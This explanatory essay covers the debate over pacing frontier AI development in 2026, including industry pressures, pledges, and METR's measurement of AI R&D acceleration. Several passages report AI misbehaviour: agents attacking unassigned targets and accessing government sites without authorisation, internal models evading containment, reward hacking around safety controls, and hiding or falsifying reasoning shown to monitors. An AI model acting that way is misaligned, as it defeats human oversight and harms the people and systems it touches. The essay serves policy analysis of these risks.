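Frontier AI companies raise large sums from investors, who expect a return. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. When Karpf wrote in September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, had reported two profitable quarters in a row, and was telling investors that its potential market exceeded $30 trillion. A company in this position has a great deal to lose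 by slowing down, though it might also benefit from a slowdown that preserved its lead.

Anthropic's shares began trading in November. Less than two weeks later, Amodei published the essay that disclosed the six-week training delay. Being a public company didn't prevent the disclosure, but Anthropic may have decided on the delay before the listing, so the delay is weak evidence of how shareholders will affect later decisions.

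In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do that work better as a private company. Staying private spares OpenAI the pressure of a daily share price, but its existing investors still want a return.

Customers may dislike a slowdown too. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' pledges had unsettled some startups that buy from them, though the effect on the AI companies' share offerings was unclear. A startup that has planned a product around next year's model has good reason to worry if that model might be late.

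Customers also compete with researchers for chips, so heavy demand can leave fewer for research in the short term, though the revenue later pays for more. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra was straining its computing power, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

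Suppliers also have a financial interest in the pace of AI development. Nvidia, whose main customers include Meta, sells more chips when AI development and data centres grow. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was wary of a uniform slowdown.

Investors do not always favour speed. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) cites an OpenAI investor who said that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. Losing those researchers could be a greater financial risk to such an investor than a delay.

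### Why researchers have power over executives

The best AI researchers are scarce and hard to replace. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, cites one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number had since grown, but few people could advance the state of the art, and training more took years. Star researchers could earn $5 million or more a year. Later in 2025, as companies competed for staff, pay packages for a small elite reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Unhappy researchers can join a rival or start one, as the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic did.

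Recruitment can also spread safety practices between companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. This is his own account, and a reputation for responsible practices helps Anthropic hire.

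Researchers' power has limits. *Researchers United?* observes that perhaps no single employee could stop a model's release, and that executives control training budgets. When people resign because they cannot change a company's direction, others replace them, often with similar ideas. Researchers may also lose some of their power as AI agents do more of the research, because resignations do less harm to a company that needs fewer people.

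Staff showed their power most clearly in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive. Most employees threatened to leave, and the company reinstated him within days. The board, which included outside directors, had the formal authority to remove him but could not keep him out. Staff used their power to protect an executive from the board that was supposed to oversee him, not to ask for slower research, so staff influence will not always increase caution.

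### Employees' calls for caution

In July 2026, many employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development at the frontier. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but wrote that industry, government and society may need the option to buy time. They also wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

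The statement's website lists 1,171 signatories. They include Amodei, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, two months before Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown. Several of these people help set the pace at their own companies. Their signatures suggest they thought slowing down alone would sacrifice too much or achieve too little. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

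In early September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, publicly attacked the company's safety practices and warned about the threat AI poses to humanity. Several colleagues still at Anthropic endorsed his concerns, which gave the criticism more weight than a complaint from one former employee but did not by itself change any company rule.

Staff have had a more visible effect on political decisions. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. According to Curi, employees say they also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California.

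OpenAI disputes how much the employees mattered. A spokesperson told Curi that the company has plenty of internal debate, but its policy positions ultimately follow from what it sees in its technology and how fast that technology is advancing. Executives were also adapting to safety incidents and public anger over AI, so researchers may have pushed them in a direction they were already going.

On October 1, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The company said they had broken the "deep level of trust" it needs to keep its systems safe. Curi took the dismissals as a sign that OpenAI would tolerate only limited dissent. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect their secrets, and the public evidence doesn't show that OpenAI dismissed anyone for criticising it. But the dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they disclose, and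 employees are one of the few sources of information about the company's unpublished research.

### Doubts about unreleased models

By late November, some of the concern had moved to unreleased models. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies told Mills (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026) that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. They said these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests.

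The sources said that more capable models are better at cheating to get their rewards during reinforcement learning, sometimes by getting around safety controls. They also said that researchers rely on a model's written reasoning to see whether it is breaking rules, but that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden this reasoning or written a misleading version for the monitors.

Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. They also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but it would not slow research. The models could still help build their successors, and chips that would have served customers might become available for training.

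Researchers and other employees also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. The sources were anonymous, and nobody has published a survey of how many colleagues agree with them. But two dozen sources are enough to show that the worry extends well beyond a few public critics.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. The reply did not directly answer those who wanted to stop training. Anthropic's reply addressed internal models. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson said, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training and that it may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson cited the delay to pre-training as an example.

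### The calls to slow down in September

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind*. *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (Deutscher, 2026) reports his view that leading companies should voluntarily develop models more slowly, and that such slowdowns should become "commonplace" until the industry has safety standards. At a staff meeting soon afterwards, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, though agreement might be difficult.

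In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a group of OpenAI's agents worked together to attack targets nobody had assigned them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, more capable agents with similar aims could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not publish a calculation for the timeline or the damage estimate.

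He also said he had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or carry out significant cyberattacks. Researchers could not have learned much from them about how more powerful systems might fail. He now supports slowing down because current models give researchers far more to study in the extra time.

Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, the only step he committed Anthropic to immediately. Frontier companies in democratic countries would also agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. This step would need government support because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Democratic governments would meanwhile try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models under the plan, and Amodei expected progress to still seem fast.

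Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI division, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed ninety minutes later that companies need to pace frontier AI development. That evening Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but "the details need working through".

Those details included what "slow" meant. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety cases and monitoring have significant costs. He thought pacing was well worth it. A company could meet this description by adding safety checks to its existing research, without any agreed limit on its speed. Musk supported pacing but was wary of letting the large companies lead a joint oversight body.

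OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind discussed common standards and outside evaluation. One idea was an industry-funded body modelled on the regulator that American brokerage firms fund to oversee themselves. The Financial Times judged that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to prevent excessive regulation and gain influence over the rules. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying, about twice as much as a year earlier, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, about three times as much.

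David Sacks, a former Trump administration official who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, suspected the same motive. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies they regulate. Altman said soon after that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety.

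### Which pledges changed a decision

OpenAI soon slowed some of its work. In the week of September 21, it paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that on September 28 the company also delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" when the company weighed this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

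These changes were real, but Altman's endorsement of pacing probably explains little of them. The training pause followed OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had already paused some frontier training for safety reasons in August. Delaying the release of GPT-6.1 Astra did not in itself limit research on later models.

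Anthropic's six-week delay to the start of a large training run is better evidence that a commitment to pacing changed a research decision. Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay. The company wanted time to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment work, and he was prepared to extend the delay. But Anthropic may have used the chips and staff for other research in the meantime, so it may have lost much less than six weeks of progress overall.

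Anthropic has also adopted an experimental rule that applies to the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to improve the capabilities of future ones. If a new generation took six months, the wait would lengthen the cycle by at most about 8 percent, and by less if other work continued in the meantime. Amodei describes the rule as a small first step.

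The promise to admit embedded evaluators has also had some effect. Anthropic has begun working with them, and OpenAI has announced a pilot. Embedded evaluators change what outsiders can see but do not in themselves slow research. Musk and Hassabis posted in support of Amodei, but their posts did not commit their companies to any particular delay.

The companies made the least progress on coordination, although the payoff table suggests they need it most. Each delay so far has been one company's decision, and that company can end it alone. At the end of November, Amodei was still proposing a law to govern the pace of frontier AI.

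## How the pace of research is measured

Frontier AI companies have no agreed way to measure the pace of their research, and a limit on that pace can't be enforced without one. METR made the most thorough outside attempt so far to measure it when it studied Anthropic between August and October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

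Researchers can measure the models, through benchmark scores and the length of the tasks that models finish, and the work of the people who build them, through surveys and counts of code. The figures for people are much larger than those for models, mainly because research involves a lot more than writing code.

### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, and the simplest measure of pace is how quickly new models' scores rise. But the scores have no natural scale. Going from 95 to 97 percent may take more progress than going from 50 to 60, if the last few problems are the hardest. A benchmark can therefore show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. It also stops being useful once the best models solve nearly everything in it.

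The research group Epoch AI tries to avoid both problems by combining many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch uses models' benchmark results to jointly estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. As older benchmarks become too easy to distinguish between models, harder ones take their place. Anthropic has its own version, AECI, which it can apply to models it has not released.

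How steeply the index rises still depends on how much its designers assume the tasks differ in difficulty. The harder they assume the hardest tasks are compared with the rest, the more the index rises when those tasks are solved, so the same results can appear as modest progress or a large jump.

Combining companies' figures can also mislead. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives an example from revenue. Excluding Google's Gemini, the frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's about ten times, so the total grew faster as Anthropic came to make up more of it. An industry-wide measure of AI capabilities could likewise rise faster because a faster-improving company had taken the lead.

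### The length of task a model can finish

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50 percent. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's researchers first time people with the relevant expertise on a set of tasks. They then run a model on the same tasks and work out how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

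In early 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, which had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, it was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the time horizon by about 10 in a year, compared with about 3.3 when it doubles every seven months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new and harder set of tasks.

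A time horizon is easier to picture than a number of index points, but it is becoming expensive to measure because someone has to pay skilled people to spend days on each task to get a human time for comparison. Most of the tasks involve software and have answers that can be checked, so a model with a 27-hour horizon may still fail at much shorter work that requires judgement. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models, but a company may have been using a stronger one internally for months.

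### Surveys of staff and counts of code

Surveying researchers about how much AI speeds them up is easy, but people are poor judges of their own speed. In a METR experiment that ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20 percent longer when they could use AI tools, yet they thought the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI today, but the error in the developers' estimates is still a good reason to distrust such surveys.

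*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems with a larger experiment that METR began in August 2025. The experiment required developers to do some tasks without AI, and as AI became more useful, a growing number refused to take part. Those who refused were probably the ones whom AI helped most, so the results would have understated its effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. Finally, it could not reliably time developers who had several AI agents working at once.

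A survey answer can also mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines the claim that Mythos, Anthropic's largest line of models, made the company's employees four times more productive. Taken literally, this would mean that Anthropic valued AI assistance as much as having technical staff who worked four times as fast without it. Everything would have to go four times faster, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood thought this very unlikely. An employee who reports a fourfold gain may only mean that certain tasks now take a quarter of the time.

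Code is easier to count. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per person per day to the company's shared software as they had between 2021 and 2024. But AI tends to use more lines for the same job. In METR's early 2025 experiment, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Developers may also now write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as an extra test or a chart that one person looks at once.

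### Why faster coding does not speed research equally

Suppose all of this code were as good as the old code. Research would still not go eight times faster, because Amdahl's law applies here too. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, then work that used to take one day now takes (1 − p) + p/s days, and

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding is half the work and becomes eight times faster, research as a whole goes 1/(0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.8, times faster. Even if coding took no time at all, research would go only twice as fast. Widening the share of work that AI speeds up makes more difference. If AI made 90% of the work eight times faster, research would go about 4.7 times faster. A measure of pace therefore has to track how much of the research AI can help with, as well as how well it helps with coding.

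The formula assumes that every result needs the same mix of coding and other work. On that assumption, a company whose coding became eight times faster would produce only about 1.8 times as much code, because the other work would take as long as before. Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much, so either the mix has changed or much of the new code is worth little. The mix could change if researchers used quickly written code to replace some of their other work, such as by testing ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test.

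Economists often model this kind of substitution with a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If coding and other work matter equally, eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If AI's code is also 1.8 times as wordy, which is within METR's range, the real increase in code is about 4.4 times and output rises only 2.1 times. The same eightfold increase in code could therefore multiply one researcher's output by anything from a little under 2 to nearly 3. The company also needs chips to run the experiments.

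### METR's study of Anthropic

Anthropic has data that outsiders normally lack, including scores for unreleased models, and in August 2026 it let METR examine some of this data. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5.

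Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the data it saw. The data included measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. METR also looked at staff numbers, employee surveys and how much AI the staff used.

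METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Those dates let METR place models that were never released to the public on the same timeline as those that were. Using only the launch dates would have put the advances too late or missed them.

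METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse particular requests and remove non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety research, before METR had reached any conclusion.

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the study. Anthropic did give METR free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

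Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that can be graded. METR was unsure how well the finding applies to open-ended work, such as deciding which research question is worth a year's effort.

The benchmark evidence comes from AECI. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement also drew on the evidence that Anthropic removed, so readers cannot reconstruct that judgement from the benchmark figures alone.

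### How the estimate changes with the analysis

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR tried other assumptions, including about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1, a barely noticeable acceleration, to 2.9, which would fit nearly three years of progress into one. METR judged that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

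The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Which explanation is right matters for an industry-wide rule, because a regulator would have to decide whether to compare each company with its own past or with its rivals.

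According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku model had put the acceleration at about 1.7, and including newer, unreleased models raised the estimate to about 1.9. He thinks these models also weaken the rival explanation that Anthropic made one large jump when it introduced Mythos and then carried on at its old pace. With only the public models, it is hard to tell such a jump from a steeper trend, which would keep adding to the company's lead.

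A mixture of the two remains possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw METR's graph with different trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the data quite well. This is one reader's informal exercise on a graph with few points, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the analyst's choice of trend line.

| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
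|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, before the newest internal models | About 1.7 |
| dprkay's alternative, with a single jump at Mythos | 1.63 after the jump |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's range across alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |

A more basic objection is that AI research assistants may not have caused the faster pace. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models had a very similar acceleration about a year earlier. Their scores on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they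 weren't good enough. Anthropic's scores showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

According to nostalgebraist, each company has sped up once, by about a factor of two. If AI had sped up the whole frontier a second time, the frontier should now be advancing four times as fast as before 2024. A single speed-up fits METR's lower figure for all developers, and METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. A one-off benefit from reinforcement learning should put Anthropic's scores on a steeper but straight line, while a loop in which AI improves AI should make the line keep bending upwards. Another year of scores, including those of internal models, would help to decide between these explanations.

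### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80 percent, but called this guess substantially uncertain. If the contributions simply add up, a pace 1.9 times the old one is the old pace plus 0.9, of which AI supplied about 0.7. With AI's contribution alone, Anthropic would then be moving about 1.7 times as fast as before.

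METR was much more confident in ruling out another explanation, faster growth in the computing power used for training, which some observers had suspected when they saw how large Mythos was. In interviews, one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI. "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much," wrote Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer.

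Employees also answered informal polls on Slack. In October, they estimated on average that the best internal model sped up their personal work about twelvefold. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The twelvefold figure may be compatible with a doubling of overall progress, although the gap between the two looks absurd.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much faster algorithms must improve for the overall pace of AI progress to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence. She starts from the fact that AI capabilities grow through more computing power and better algorithms, and that AI assistance mostly speeds up progress on the algorithms. In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in a year instead of a ninefold one. If computing power still grows only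 threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra estimates that algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as normal, and widens this range to 2 to 3 to allow for doubts about the size and cause of the speed-up.

Researchers also need chips to test new algorithms. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each:

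algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If chips grow at the same rate as before, making algorithms improve two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so even keeping the new pace takes more and more help from AI. Cotra therefore estimates about 10 times for the present, with a wide margin, which is close to the figure from the Slack polls.

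That agreement is weak evidence. If labour mattered somewhat more than experiments, much less labour would be enough. The polls may also be far too high or far too low. Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused a doubling. If reinforcement learning caused a good part of it, as nostalgebraist suspects, researchers needed much less help from AI to produce the rest.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) draws a more limited lesson from METR's result. Some economists had argued that extra research labour would make little difference without more chips for experiments. Davidson thinks the strongest versions of that view are ruled out, because progress has since roughly doubled without faster growth in computing power. But progress could still be slowed later by a shortage of chips, or by algorithms that only show their value in very large training runs. He now expects AI to fully automate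 AI research much sooner than he had thought, but is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating by itself.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year. Most of what METR measured was still AI helping people do research faster, and it did not find that AI was already improving itself without people. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

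### Anthropic's own estimates

Before METR's study, the public relied mainly on Anthropic's own account of how fast its research was going. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It based this partly on a survey of how employees used Opus 4.6.

METR reviewed that argument in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. The survey had a small sample, coarse answer options and a problematic framing, and METR's earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, the argument focused on full automation and left out the danger that AI could substantially speed up research well before it could do all of it.

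METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but it had also run its own tests of the model, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating any important field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also mentions evidence that Anthropic had not made public, including internal tests of AI research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR recommended larger surveys with finer answer options and asked Anthropic to report measures that would give earlier warning of progress.

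Anthropic published its next Risk Report on August 14. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's position was that Claude was writing a large majority of the code going into its own software, and that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's commentary on the document, Anthropic was noticeably less confident in that rating than before, because its best task-based tests had become too easy for its models.

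Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version, which METR read, than in the public one. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of Anthropic's early indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

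The distinction matters because Anthropic's scaling policy uses a doubling of progress as a threshold. Crossing it would bring extra security work and outside review, but would not stop any research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. These findings are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. METR's review came out on November 5, nearly four months after the date it covered. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz noted at the time, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that it had not.

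By early November, Anthropic had told investors, in its filing for a share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings and the policy that Anthropic had already met it.

The evidence is inconclusive, partly because the estimates use different baselines. Anthropic's August estimate compares the pace of its research with what it would be without AI, while METR's compares it with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If new ideas are getting harder to find, research without AI would have slowed down, and Anthropic's comparison would give a larger number than METR's. The policy requires a doubling relative to both the pace without AI and Anthropic's fastest earlier pace. METR's baseline period may have been relatively slow for Anthropic, which would make the acceleration look too large.

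A threshold of 2 falls inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so more careful arithmetic on the same scores could not show whether Anthropic is above or below it. Under the policy, Anthropic decides what to do when the measure is this imprecise.

### The dispute over perplexity

At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders suggested a different measure as part of a proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. The idea came from Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, who favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

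A language model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a passage of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

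Perplexity avoids some weaknesses of the other measures. It needs no human graders, and nobody has to spend 27 hours on a task to provide a comparison. It changes smoothly, so it can show small improvements, and it doesn't run out of hard questions as a benchmark does. It also measures prediction, which is what a model is trained to do during pre-training, when it acquires most of its general knowledge. Two companies could in principle test their models on the same passages and compare the results directly, without agreeing on which tasks matter or how hard each one is.

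Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the question. But he objected to using perplexity as the measure of pace, arguing that it misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

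AI agents illustrate the first objection. Predicting the next word of an article has little to do with noticing a failed experiment, changing the plan and carrying on for two days. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly at that kind of work if only one had been trained to do it.

A company could game the measure by training its model on the test passages, or on very similar text, so that its perplexity was lower than its general ability would produce. Under a limit, however, the company would want its model to look less capable, and it could adjust the model to predict ordinary text slightly worse but do its real work just as well. Even without gaming, models that split text into longer tokens are harder to compare with others, because each token is harder to predict. Companies would have to correct for that, for instance by measuring the uncertainty per character.

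Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is probably the most serious, because it concerns what companies would do if they obeyed the limit. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it any better at predicting text. A company that had reached its perplexity limit could therefore keep advancing by moving chips from pre-training to reinforcement learning. Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic say that more capable models have become better at cheating to get their rewards during reinforcement learning.

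Kaplan's figures are also evidence against measuring the pace of research by computing power, though that would be even simpler. He wrote that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders had typically overestimated how many operations the models took. A regulator who tracked only the size of training runs would have missed much of the acceleration that METR found.

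## Why outside scientists are usually left out

Scientists outside the frontier AI companies rarely see the evidence that the companies use to judge their own pace, and they have even less say in how the companies respond to it. Some of this is deliberate, because companies guard their research methods and choose who may examine them. Most of it probably happens by default, because companies make decisions quickly, few independent people are qualified to advise on them, and no law requires a company to consider how fast its research should go.

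### Trade secrets and security

The best-documented case of exclusion came after METR studied Anthropic. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found it hard even to describe some of these redactions without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

On November 27, 2026, a committee of the UK House of Commons wrote to Anthropic asking for the full report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White 2026), White conceded that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne recognised the case for not publishing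 the material but saw no reason not to show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for it again by December 11.

Companies have both safety and commercial reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, while some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Commercial secrets can also matter for safety. If Anthropic published a more efficient way to train models, its rivals could copy it, and the whole industry might speed up. Kaplan's finding that better algorithms contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities makes this worry more serious.

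Each organisation that holds a company's secrets gives thieves another target. In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March. The key worked only for public models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive either time, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security.

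Anthropic and OpenAI also feared that outside evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), which relies on anonymous sources. The companies and evaluators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. In *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Stan (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that evaluators it has previously worked with decide for themselves what to publish.

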